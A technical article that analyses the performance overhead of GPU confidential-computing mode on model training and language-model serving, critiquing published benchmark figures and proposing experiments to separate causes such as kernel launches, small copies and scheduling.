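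1. Each GPU divides its gradients into as many chunks as there are GPUs.
2. It sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. With *n* GPUs, after *n* − 1 steps each GPU holds one finished chunk.
3. The finished chunks travel around the ring for another *n* − 1 steps, until every GPU has all of them.

When communication between GPUs is protected, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at every step. With *n* GPUs, that makes 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per exchange. PyTorch starts an exchange whenever it has collected a certain amount of gradient data, so that the transfer can overlap with the remaining arithmetic. ResNet-50 needed 5 exchanges per iteration, and GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needed 142. On four GPUs, that comes to 60 operations per iteration for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

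On two GPUs, the slowdown ranged from 1.97-fold for ResNet-50 to 16.78-fold for GPT-2 Large. On four, it was 3.29-fold for ResNet-50, 41.6-fold for GPT-2 XL, and 8.68-fold on average. The 8.68 figure can't be an ordinary average of the six models, which would be at least 9.7 if one model ran 41.6 times slower and the other five at least 3.29 times slower. Lee and colleagues may have used a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values.

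The GPT-2 runs were also an unfavorable case. GPU memory limited GPT-2 XL to one training example per GPU in each iteration, compared with 1,024 images for the ResNets. The GPUs therefore did little arithmetic between gradient exchanges, while the amount of data exchanged depended only on the size of the model.

### How slow was the emulated encryption?

A rough calculation suggests that the encryption code accounts for most of the 41.6-fold figure. Without protection, iterations took between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds on two GPUs, and somewhat longer on four. Even at 0.2 seconds, a 41.6-fold slowdown adds about 8.1 seconds per iteration, or 57 milliseconds for each of GPT-2 XL's 142 exchanges of about 44 MB. Asad and Grunseid measured 156 gigabytes per second for the same kind of exchange on four B200s with real encryption, and at that rate 44 MB would take roughly half a millisecond. So the emulated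 encryption was about a hundred times slower than the whole protected exchange on current hardware.

NVIDIA had planned to use faster hardware from the start. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explained in 2023 that dedicated copy engines in each GPU would encrypt data before sending it over NVLink and decrypt it on arrival, so the main processors wouldn't have to. NVIDIA then released Hopper's multi-GPU mode without NVLink encryption, so no Hopper product used the design that Lee and colleagues emulated. They knew of this mode and argue that their design is safer because it doesn't require customers to trust the connections between GPUs. Blackwell later removed the need for that trust by encrypting NVLink traffic in hardware.

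The emulation is better evidence about the effect of batching. When Lee and colleagues raised the size of each exchange from 44 to 430 MB, the number of exchanges fell from 145 to 9 and the encryption time per exchange rose only 1.6-fold, so total encryption time fell by 90%. Fewer, larger exchanges should also help on real hardware, because Verma and Drean's measurements show that it too has a fixed delay per exchange, though a much smaller one.

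The 3.03-fold slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs comes from this setting, but it doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' other numbers. They also report that the change made protected training 7.31 times faster, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold. The 90% drop in encryption time would reduce it to about 5-fold. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 3.03-fold figure may be too low even for the emulated system.

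The overhead also depends on how the GPUs share the work. In a test of GPT-2 XL with fully sharded training, where each GPU stores only part of the model, the same encryption code lengthened training by 21% on two GPUs. This arrangement needed only five exchanges per iteration.

### Training in real CC mode

Two groups have since measured training on eight GPUs with NVIDIA's own protection. Asad and Grunseid report how much longer each training step took, while Verma and Drean report how much throughput fell. A step that takes 25% longer lowers throughput by 20%, so the table gives each result in both forms.

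| GPUs | Training run | Increase in step time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13% | 12% |
| | Same model, 8-bit | 24% | 19% |
| | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, tuned | 11% | 10% |
| Eight H200s (Verma and Drean) | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% | 18.0% |
| | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% | 32.3% |
| Eight B300s (Verma and Drean) | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% | 21.0% |
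| | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% | 29.7% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some groups of them. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This reduces the arithmetic in each step, but the CPU still has to send many of the same commands and the GPUs still have to coordinate. Verma and Drean give this as the reason LoRA lost more performance than full training on both generations.

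Asad and Grunseid's headline training overhead of 10 to 13% leaves out their 8-bit run of the dense model, which had an overhead of 24%. Steps in that run took longer than without 8-bit numbers, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95 with CC off and 18.0 against 15.8 with CC on. This contradicts their explanation that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so that communication takes up a larger share of it. The extra overhead must have some other cause, perhaps additional small exchanges or commands that the 8-bit method needs. Since the 8-bit run was slower even with CC off, an operator with this setup would have no reason to choose it for speed.

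They also attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean's results cast doubt on this as a general explanation, because Hopper doesn't encrypt that traffic, yet the H200s lost 18 to 32% of their throughput, about as much as the B300s. Both generations have slower launches and a fixed delay in setting up each exchange, which could account for much of the loss on the B200s too.

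The two studies used models, GPUs and training software too different for a direct comparison. Asad and Grunseid split each layer of their dense model across all eight GPUs and distributed the experts of their other model among them. Verma and Drean adapted existing models with standard recipes from NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel and made one run in each mode. Comparing the rows of Verma and Drean's results doesn't isolate the effect of link encryption either, because the model changed along with the GPU. A test of that effect would need the same model, recipe and batch size on both GPU generations, and even then the launch times would differ.

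Either study is even harder to compare with that of Lee and colleagues, who trained smaller models with a full copy on every GPU and encrypted the traffic in software. But testers can now repeat their experiment without emulation. Running it on eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode would measure the overhead without link encryption, and running it on a Blackwell server would measure the overhead with hardware encryption. Until someone does this, there are no measurements from real protected hardware to compare with the 8.68-fold and 41.6-fold figures, and a company planning a training run should leave those figures out of its budget.

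## Connecting microbenchmarks to end-to-end results

With CC on, copying from CPU memory to a B300 can run at a fifth of its normal speed, and each kernel launch can take more than three times as long. Yet some protected services lose only 1 or 2% of their throughput. This is possible because a service spends only part of its time copying and launching kernels, and it can often do both while the GPU is busy.

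### Adding up the operations

If a program does one thing at a time, its overall slowdown is the sum of each operation's share of the unprotected running time multiplied by that operation's own slowdown:

overall slowdown = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

Here f is an operation's share of the total time with CC off, and s is how many times as long the operation takes with CC on. The shares add up to 1.

In a hypothetical decode step, GPU arithmetic takes 95% of the time, launches take 3% and copies take 2%. If CC mode doesn't slow the arithmetic but makes launches take 4.5 times as long and copies 5 times as long, the whole step takes 0.95 × 1 + 0.03 × 4.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.185 times as long, an overhead of 18.5%.

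The shares have to come from the unprotected run. In the protected run of the same example, launches take 11.4% of the step and copies 8.4%, because CC mode has already lengthened them. A tester who put those shares into the formula would get an overhead of 74%.

An operation's share of the total time also changes with the hardware. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured Qwen 2.5 7B answering one request at a time, without a TEE. Launching a kernel took about 30 microseconds of CPU time with either GPU tested, but the kernel then ran for about 10 microseconds on an H100 and about 200 on an L4, a much slower GPU. CUDA graphs shortened the decode step by 21% on the H100 (from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds) and by 3% on the L4 (from 64.48 to 62.50). The H100 gained more because launches made up more of its step, so it would also lose more if CC mode slowed them down.

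### What overlap changes

The formula fails when operations overlap. A CPU can usually launch the next kernel while the GPU is still running the last one, so in a long series of kernels the time per kernel is roughly the launch time or the run time, whichever is longer. The table applies this to Asad and Grunseid's launch times on a B200, 3.45 microseconds with CC off and 15.7 with CC on.

| Running time of each kernel | Time per kernel, CC off | Time per kernel, CC on | Slowdown with overlap | Slowdown without overlap |
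|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 µs | 20 µs | 20 µs | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 10 µs | 10 µs | 15.7 µs | 1.57 | 1.91 |
| 2 µs | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.55 | 3.25 |

Overlap between kernel launches and GPU execution completely hides the slower launches when kernels are long. When kernels are very short, it makes the relative slowdown worse, because launch time determines the total run time both with and without the TEE, and the GPU's work adds nothing to either total.

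CC mode can also prevent copies from overlapping with GPU work. Suppose a copy takes 1 millisecond and runs in the background of a 10-millisecond step, so it adds no time with CC off. If CC mode makes the GPU wait for the copy, the step takes 11 milliseconds, even if the copy itself is no slower. A microbenchmark of the copy would miss this 10% overhead in the service.

Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, put overlap into the sum explicitly:

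total time = (1 − α) × copy time + launch time + Σ (1 − β) × kernel time + other time

α is the fraction of copying that overlaps with other work. Each kernel has its own β, the fraction of its time that overlaps with launches. Launch time includes the gaps between launches, kernel time includes the wait before a kernel starts, and "other" is mostly allocating and freeing memory.

This works well for accounting for a run already measured, but it is harder to use for prediction because α and β change when CC mode is on. A tester who measures them with CC off and then multiplies the copy and launch times by their slowdowns can get the wrong total.

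### Copies six times slower, training 7% slower

Yang and colleagues used the model to study a single H100 NVL with an Intel server. They ran the protected tests in a TDX VM and the baseline in an ordinary VM. To keep the timings steady, they fixed the CPU's clock speed and confined each VM to the 16 cores nearest the GPU. Most of their programs were short scientific and graph benchmarks.

They set the GPU to DevTools mode to read its performance counters, so the ratios below are better evidence of where time goes than of exact production speeds.

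| Operation | Average time with CC on, relative to CC off |
|---|---|
| Copying data | 5.80 |
| Launching a kernel | 1.42 |
| Waiting between launches | 1.43 |
| Waiting for a launched kernel to start | 2.32 |
| Running a kernel on data in GPU memory | 1.0048 |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 |
| Freeing GPU memory | 10.54 |

Individual programs varied widely around the averages. Copies took 1.17 times as long in one program and 19.69 times as long in another, a two-dimensional convolution called 2dconv. The largest launch slowdown, 5.31 times, came from a program that launched only ten kernels.

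That launch result probably reflects start-up work. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues launched two kernels a hundred times each and found that the first launch of each was much slower than the rest. They also traced one launch and found that, with CC on, the driver allocated a bounce buffer and converted private memory to shared memory, which required calls out of the VM to the TDX module and the host. A program with ten launches can spread this work over only a few launches, whereas a language model server repeats the same launches for hours.

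Slow launches mattered most in programs with many short kernels. Yang and colleagues define a kernel-to-launch ratio, which compares kernel running time with launch time, including the gaps. One clustering program made 1,611 launches and had a low ratio, so it finished later in CC mode. In other programs, launches slowed just as visibly on the timeline, but the kernels ran long enough to cover the delay.

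The same machine slowed down much less on AI workloads, by amounts that could not have been predicted from the 5.80-fold average for copies. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition models and lost an average of 24% of throughput with 64 images per batch, but only 7.3% with 1,024. For Llama 3 8B with 16-bit weights on vLLM, losses calculated from their rounded results range from zero to about 12%, except at one batch size where the protected server was slightly faster.

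### The 164,030-fold slowdown

With unified memory, the study's 2dconv kernel took 164,030 times as long as in the baseline, a far larger slowdown than any other published on the subject. The average across all programs was 189 times as long.

Unified memory lets a program use one set of addresses for CPU and GPU memory. The programmer doesn't copy anything explicitly. When the GPU needs data that are still in CPU memory, it triggers a page fault, and the driver moves the data while the kernel waits. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, instrumented NVIDIA's driver to see what happens next in CC mode:

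1. The GPU records its faults in a buffer and interrupts the CPU.
2. The driver collects up to 256 faults into a batch and works out which pages to move.
3. The CPU encrypts each 4 KB page in software and sends it through the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU decrypts the pages, and the driver tells it to retry the failed accesses.
5. The kernel continues until it reaches more missing data, and the cycle starts again.

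Encryption needs a number, called an initialization vector, that never repeats under the same key. The CPU and GPU derive it from a counter that advances with each transfer, so neither has to send it to the other. But the CPU can't encrypt a page ahead of time, because the page's place in the transfer order is unknown until after the page fault. Yang and Jog found that the driver's thread often sat idle between batches, when it could otherwise have been encrypting. It encrypted only 1.3 gigabytes per second, because the driver uses Linux kernel functions that don't spread the work over several cores.

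A rough calculation shows how this makes the ratio so large. An H100 NVL can read its own memory at about 3.9 terabytes per second, 3,000 times the encryption speed. A convolution does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so a kernel waiting for encrypted data could easily slow 3,000-fold. The remaining factor of about 55 would have to come from handling the faults and from a baseline kernel that finished almost instantly.

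The choice of baseline inflates the ratio further. The baseline has neither CC nor unified memory, so its kernel starts with all the data already in GPU memory, and the time spent copying them there counts separately. With unified memory, the transfer happens inside the kernel's running time. The 164,030 therefore compares a kernel plus its data transfers with a kernel alone, and it is not the slowdown of the whole program. Unified memory without CC already made kernels 5.29 times slower on average. Dividing 189 by 5.29 leaves a factor of about 36 for CC mode, which is the fairer figure for someone who already uses unified memory. (The division is legitimate because the averages must be geometric: an ordinary average that included 164,030 would run into the thousands.)

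This could matter for a model too large for GPU memory, if the program relies on unified memory to bring in the missing parts. It doesn't apply to a language model server that loads its weights once and keeps them on the GPU.

Yang and Jog also show that a drop in encryption's share of the time doesn't always mean lower overhead. In a matrix multiplication benchmark, they made the driver fetch neighboring pages in advance less readily. Encryption's share of the driver's fault-handling time fell from 44% to 16%, but the number of fault batches rose from 149 to 1,310, and the extra handling outweighed the saving.

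### A model based on kernel launches

Asad and Grunseid went further than most testers and tried to predict a real server's overhead from a microbenchmark. Their model is simple:

added time per decode step = number of submissions × about 12 microseconds

A submission is one command sent to the GPU, either a single kernel launch or the replay of a graph. The 12 microseconds is the difference between the launch time with the TEE on (15.7 microseconds) and off (3.45). The time spent waiting for the GPU to finish barely changed, from 1.62 microseconds with the TEE off to 1.67 with it on.

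A synthetic program tests the idea by imitating a decode step for eight requests. It has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, one final multiplication, and a copy of the result back to the CPU, for about 181 launches. It uses no serving framework, so nothing else should interfere.

| How the CPU sends the work | CC off | CC on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
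| The whole step as one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

This is strong evidence that launches can dominate the overhead, because the GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows and recording the launches in a graph removes nearly all the loss.

The step slowed more than the 12-microsecond model predicts, though. If each of the 181 launches added 12.25 microseconds, the step would grow by 2,217 microseconds and take 1.84 times as long. It grew by 3,714 microseconds, or about 20.5 per launch. Accounting for overlap widens the gap. With CC off, 181 launches at 3.45 microseconds should take 624 microseconds, but replacing them with a graph saved only 144, so most of the launch time must have overlapped with the GPU's own work. If the launches with CC on had overlapped as well, they would have taken 2,842 microseconds in total, barely longer than the GPU needed for the arithmetic.

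A launch in the synthetic step therefore took much longer than a launch in the simple test. One possible reason is that a matrix multiplication from NVIDIA's library carries more data with its launch than a trivial kernel does, or starts more than one kernel. Asad and Grunseid don't discuss the difference. Their result for a smaller loop is closer to the model. Using a graph reduced the time for a step with eight kernels and a token selection from 172.6 to 45.2 microseconds, which is roughly 16 microseconds for each launch avoided.

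The route a GPU kernel launch takes is also uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, and their trace of system calls shows traffic on that path. But Gu and colleagues found that on the H100 this processor communicates only with NVIDIA's Linux kernel driver, mainly to manage resources. A separate security processor accepts commands from the CUDA driver, which programs use to launch GPU kernels. The B200 may work differently, and the measured delay is real whichever processor causes it.

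### Where the 185 submissions come from

Asad and Grunseid then measured a real server running Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM 0.22, with one B200 and eight concurrent requests. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second with CC off and 1,179 with CC on. At eight tokens per step, that is 4.51 milliseconds per step with CC off and 6.79 with CC on, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds.

They attribute this difference to about 185 submissions per step. They say vLLM can't put a whole decode step into one graph. It splits the graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, so it still has to send many commands. They write that the synthetic test "predicted the serving penalty to the submission."

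But the submission count comes from the result it is supposed to predict. "Working backward" from the two throughputs, Asad and Grunseid divided 2.28 milliseconds by the added time per submission and got about 185. They report no separate count. Dividing any slowdown by 12 microseconds gives some number of submissions, so this calculation couldn't have contradicted the model. If each submission added 20.5 microseconds, as in the synthetic step, the same division would give 111.

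Qwen lists 32 layers for the 9B model, which allows a partial check of the total of 185. If vLLM split the graph at every layer, it would have 33 pieces to replay and 32 gaps between them, and each gap would need nearly five separate launches to reach 185. That is possible, but then 185 is not the number of splits. The synthetic step's similar total of 181 doesn't support the 185 figure either, because that program has 36 layers and sends every multiplication separately.

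It is also unclear whether vLLM split the graph at all. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, a guide to the current software, describes splitting as a past default. vLLM now replays one full graph by default when every request in the batch is decoding, but it falls back to split graphs for attention methods that don't support full ones. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B use Gated DeltaNet, which isn't on the guide's list of supported methods. Asad and Grunseid don't report which mode their server used.

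Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give a different cause for this loss. They attribute the 50% longer step on unmodified vLLM to the blocking copy of tokens back to the CPU. Both causes may contribute, but they can't each account for the whole 2.28 milliseconds.

### A model based on small copies

Yin and Wang started from vLLM's end-to-end slowdown and used a profile to trace the lost time to small copies. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests, prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, and CUDA graphs on. After warm-up, the server produced 5,070 tokens per second with CC off and 3,729 with CC on. TPOT rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds.

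PyTorch's profiler recorded the time spent in each kind of copy:

| Kind of copy | Calls | Average, CC off | Average, CC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate new memory and copy to the GPU | 1,138 | 31.7 µs | 1,389 µs |
| Copy into memory allocated earlier | 2,628 | 25.1 µs | 31.0 µs |
| Copy prepared inputs | 260 | 18.2 µs | 18.4 µs |
| Copies for attention | 192 | 27.0 µs | 27.8 µs |

The first kind of copy slowed 44-fold. Each call took 1,357 microseconds longer, so the 1,138 calls account for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that CC mode added. vLLM makes six of these copies in each step to tell the GPU where to find and put certain values. Together they should add 8.1 milliseconds per step, close to the 8.7-millisecond rise in TPOT.

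This accounting is better than Asad and Grunseid's because the profiler counted the calls, but it still doesn't establish why the calls took so long. Yin and Wang estimate that setting up a protected copy takes about 330 microseconds, which explains only a quarter of the extra time per call and leaves about a millisecond unexplained.

Yin and Wang's attempted fixes support the same conclusion. If memory allocation were the cause, reusing memory should have removed most of the loss, but it increased TPOT by 0.7 milliseconds. Only synchronous scheduling helped much. They conclude that vLLM's default scheduling starts several transfers at once, which the protected channel must carry one at a time.

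### Did launches slow the B300 server?

Yin and Wang reject launch overhead as the cause, but some of their reasons are better than others. They cite the chain of 96,000 multiplications that ran equally fast in both modes. That test put all the multiplications into one graph, so it rules out slow arithmetic but doesn't measure the effect of hundreds of separate launches. They also write that turning graphs off slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally, but they give no figures. In Verma and Drean's tests, by contrast, turning graphs off in vLLM raised the decode overhead by 25 to 35 percentage points, and Asad and Grunseid also measured a larger loss with graphs off.

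The better evidence comes from changing the graphs. Capturing the full step instead of separate pieces made vLLM slightly slower, when it should have helped if submissions between pieces were slowing the server. With synchronous scheduling in both modes, CC added only 0.36 milliseconds per token, enough for about 29 exposed submissions at 12 microseconds each. Either this server sent few commands per step or the GPU was busy enough to hide them.

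The two studies differ in almost every condition that could matter:

| | Asad and Grunseid | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and driver | B200, 595.71.05 | B300, 595.58.03 |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Requests at once | 8 | 128 |
| vLLM | 0.22 | Image tagged "latest" |
| Step time or TPOT, CC off and on | 4.51 and 6.79 ms | 21.5 and 30.2 ms |
| Added time | 2.28 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Instrument | Throughput, divided by a microbenchmark result | PyTorch profiler |
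| Proposed source | About 185 submissions | Six small copies per step |
| Count | Inferred from the slowdown | Recorded by the profiler |

Neither explanation fits the other server well. Yin and Wang's 8.7 milliseconds would require about 710 submissions of 12.25 microseconds each, in a step that already uses CUDA graphs. Asad and Grunseid expect the overhead to shrink at larger batches because the added time per step is fixed, but 2.28 milliseconds would be only 11% of Yin and Wang's unprotected TPOT, which actually increased by 40%.

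Six copies at 1,357 microseconds each would add 8.1 milliseconds to Asad and Grunseid's step, far more than they saw. At 330 microseconds each, six copies would add 1.98 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 milliseconds that they attribute to submissions. Copies could therefore explain their result nearly as well as submissions do. A match between a microbenchmark and a total is weak evidence when the tester can choose the number of operations.

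Verma and Drean's explanation, the blocking copy of tokens back to the CPU, fits both studies reasonably well. The slow calls in Yin and Wang's profile may have been waiting for something else, and the worker thread saved time in both SGLang and vLLM. The repairs on the B300 server suggest that scheduling is a more likely cause than the launches or the small copies themselves. The cause on the B200 server is still unresolved.

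### Launches slow further with several GPUs

A launch time measured on one GPU may be wrong for a server with eight. Verma and Drean found that launch overhead on Blackwell doubled between one GPU and two, when the system switches to its protected multi-GPU mode. They saw no such jump on Hopper. They don't know why, but they observed that most of the delay came from work before encryption and little from encryption itself.

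Asad and Grunseid found something similar on their B200s. A launch took about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs belonged to one protected group, compared with 15.7 on a single GPU. They conclude that the delay grows with the size of the group, but two measurements can't show this. The results would be the same if the delay rose once and then stayed level, as Verma and Drean's account suggests. Measuring groups of two and four GPUs would distinguish between these explanations.

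The difference is large enough to make a prediction wrong, since 185 submissions take 2.9 milliseconds at 15.7 microseconds each but 5.7 milliseconds at 31 microseconds each. A tester planning a multi-GPU service should therefore measure launches with the number of GPUs and the mode that the service will use.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The three explanations predict different results, so changing one suspected cause at a time on a single server can settle the dispute. The GPU, driver, model and vLLM commit should stay fixed, and each test needs runs with CC on and off.

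| Change to the server | If submissions cause the loss | If the small copies cause it | If blocking and scheduling cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay each decode step as one full graph instead of pieces | Most of the added time disappears | Little change | Little change |
| Reuse memory for the six copies | Little change | Most of the added time disappears | Little change |
| Use synchronous scheduling | Little change | Little change | Most of the added time disappears |

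The tester can make the first change by switching vLLM's `cudagraph_mode` setting between `PIECEWISE` and `FULL_DECODE_ONLY`. vLLM replaces an unsupported choice with the nearest supported one, so the tester has to confirm which mode ran. The tester should count the submissions per step in a separate traced run, so that the count no longer depends on the slowdown.

As a further check, a tester can insert 100 empty launches into each step, outside any graph. Under the submission model, the gap between CC on and CC off should grow by about 1.2 milliseconds. If the gap doesn't change, the GPU's other work is hiding the launches, and removing real ones won't help much.

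Yin and Wang's repairs already cover much of the table at 128 requests, and the results match the last column. Nobody has published the same tests at eight requests, where the GPU finishes each piece of work sooner and is more likely to wait for the next command. The tester should therefore run every combination at both loads. Launches could cause most of the loss at eight requests and almost none at 128, in which case each group would be right about its own server.

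## Choosing the workload and the load

With the same model, software and prompts, CC mode can reduce an eight-GPU server's throughput by about 14% on short answers and about 3% on long ones. The measured overhead also depends on the load. A test that sends too few requests can miss a large loss of capacity, and one that sends too many mostly measures queueing time.

### Answer length

Asad and Grunseid varied the answer length on eight B200s running MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. They used the patched SGLang, 1,024-token prompts and 32 concurrent requests.

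| Output tokens | CC off, tokens/s | CC on, tokens/s | Throughput loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 9 ms |

The last column follows from the throughputs. At 1,701 tokens per second, the server finishes a 256-token answer every 150 milliseconds on average, and at 1,456 it finishes one every 176 milliseconds.

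The 1.1% is probably too low. Each row comes from a single pass, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise at about two percentage points. When they ran the 2,048-token case five times in each arm, in two separate sessions, the medians gave losses of 3.6% and 2.8%, or 30 and 23 added milliseconds per request, which is in line with the shorter answers. CC mode therefore seems to add about 25 milliseconds of server time per request regardless of answer length, and a longer answer spreads that time over more tokens.

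Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to encrypted exchanges between the GPUs during prefill. A delay once per prompt fits this explanation, but slower kernel launches during prefill would produce the same pattern.

### Prompt length

Most of the delay appears to be fixed. If encrypting the prompt's data caused it, longer prompts should add more time. But in the same setup, the delay ranged from 17 to 36 milliseconds per request for prompts of 512 to 4,096 tokens, with no clear trend. A single pass with 32,768-token prompts and 16 concurrent requests showed no measurable loss of throughput. A delay of 25 milliseconds per 1,024 prompt tokens would have reduced throughput by about 30%.

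A second test by Asad and Grunseid complicates this. They turned off some of SGLang's optimizations, fixed the answers at 256 tokens, and compared two ways of dividing a model's attention layers.

| Prompt tokens | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

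A plausible explanation is that GPUs sharing an attention layer must exchange partial results for every token of the prompt, so encrypted traffic grows with prompt length. Without that sharing, a longer prompt mainly adds arithmetic, which CC mode barely slows. But the two columns also differ in model and number of GPUs, and the explanation doesn't account for the earlier 32,768-token test, which split attention across all eight GPUs and lost no performance. The growth in overhead may depend on the optimizations that were off.

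On one GPU, longer prompts usually lower the percentage overhead. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) served Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 and found that CC mode's effect on time to first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as prompts grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss on a B300 of 22% with 128-token prompts and answers, and 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers. They changed both prompt and answer length, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of either.

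Many servers split long prompts into chunks to avoid delaying other users' answers. Park and Thans (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* that this reduces the advantage, because each chunk needs its own encrypted communication.

### Concurrency can raise the overhead or lower it

Two groups increased the number of concurrent requests on eight Blackwell GPUs, both with eight-way tensor parallelism, and got opposite trends.

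| Concurrent requests | Kimi K2.6 on unadapted vLLM (Verma and Drean): increase in TPOT | MiniMax-M2.7 on patched SGLang (Asad and Grunseid): throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118% | −2.4% |
| 4 | 99% | not tested |
| 8 | not tested | −0.4% |
| 16 | 69% | 3.4% |
| 32 | 49% | 4.8% |
| 64 | not tested | 5.4% |
| 128 | not tested | 5.4% |

The difference makes sense if one server loses time at every decode step and the other loses it once per request. Unadapted vLLM waits for the token copy at every step. With more requests, each step takes longer and produces more tokens, so the wait becomes a smaller share. (Verma and Drean also switched from short to long prompts between 4 and 16 requests, which may account for some of the decline.)

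The patch removes most of SGLang's per-step wait but leaves the delay of 25 milliseconds per request. With one request at a time, the server needs almost 12 seconds for a 2,048-token answer, and the delay is 0.2% of that. With 64 at a time, it finishes an answer every 491 milliseconds, and the same delay is about 5% of that interval. The negative losses at one and eight simultaneous requests are within the noise.

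Results from other servers only partly fit this pattern. Schambach and colleagues, using a version of TensorRT-LLM from early 2025, found that the increase in TPOT fell from 73.9% at a batch size of 1 to 35.2% at 64. On NVIDIA's B300 server with adapted software and 1,024-token prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% at 4 requests to 7.5% at 128, then dropped to 4.6% at 256. With 8,192-token prompts, it stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%.

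The loss doesn't always shrink as the number of requests grows on unpatched software, either. For Qwen3-8B on stock SGLang, it rose from 34% at 16 requests to 39% at 64. This may be because the scheduler has more work per step when there are more requests, and CC mode stops it from doing that work while the GPU is busy.

### Model type and tensor parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models tend to lose more performance than dense ones of similar size. On one B300 with vLLM, Yin and Wang measured a 14.2% loss for the dense Gemma 4 31B and 27.6% for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token. They attribute the difference to more frequent small transfers in the mixture-of-experts model.

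The mixture-of-experts model's overhead may be larger mostly because its decode step is shorter, so the same delay is a larger share of it. The dense model ran with 128 concurrent requests. If the mixture-of-experts model did too, CC mode added about 9 milliseconds to each model's decode step, raising it from 54 to 63 milliseconds for the dense model and from 23 to 32 for the mixture-of-experts model. Some overhead does seem to be specific to mixture-of-experts models, since synchronous scheduling left a 5% loss for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and only about 1% for a dense one.

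Tensor parallelism adds exchanges between GPUs, and each exchange has a fixed delay in CC mode. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on vLLM with the model split across four or eight B300s.

| Concurrent requests | Performance loss, four GPUs | Performance loss, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

These figures mostly come from one run per data point, and Verma and Drean's concurrency sweep gives a loss of 48% for one request on eight GPUs, so a gap of a few percentage points between cells means little. The narrower split's advantage at low load is much larger than that.

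For MiniMax-M2.7, Asad and Grunseid found a CC overhead of 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight, so two groups of four would serve almost twice as many users as one group of eight, with CC on or off. An operator who cares about throughput would therefore never split this model across eight GPUs, and has little use for the overhead measured there. The tester should try several GPU counts with CC on and off, because the best count may differ between the two.

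### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model or an added module predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a decode step. But the CPU and GPU communicate more often in every step, which is slow in CC mode. Verma and Drean found that turning on speculative decoding raised CC mode's overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

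If those percentages are increases in TPOT, like most of their inference results, speculative decoding speeds up a protected server only if it makes an unprotected one more than about 1.4 times as fast. If the gain is smaller, it slows the protected server down. A tester should therefore measure both servers with speculative decoding on and off.

The penalty can be much smaller. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system that keeps users' data apart inside a language model server. With speculative decoding on a protected H100, a server running this system had at most 10.7% lower throughput than an unprotected server without it. The system itself accounted for at most 2.1%, which leaves roughly 9% for CC mode. The GPU generation, the software and the metric all differ from Verma and Drean's test, and the load probably does too. Load can matter a lot. When Yin and Wang tested a GLM model that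 relies heavily on speculative decoding, CC mode slowed it 1.30-fold at best and 2.42-fold at worst, when it handled one request at a time.

### Closed-loop and fixed-rate tests

A load generator is the program that sends requests to the server under test. In a closed-loop test, it simulates a fixed number of users, each of whom waits for an answer before sending the next request. With *N* users, an average response time *T* and an average pause *Z* between an answer and the next request, the server receives *N* / (*T* + *Z*) requests per second. If CC mode slows responses, *T* rises and the request rate falls, so the protected server gets an easier load than the unprotected one.

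In a fixed-rate, or open-loop, test, requests arrive at a rate the tester chooses, whether or not the server has finished the earlier ones. *Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on web servers and databases. With the server equally busy in both, average response times could be ten or more times as long in the open-loop test.

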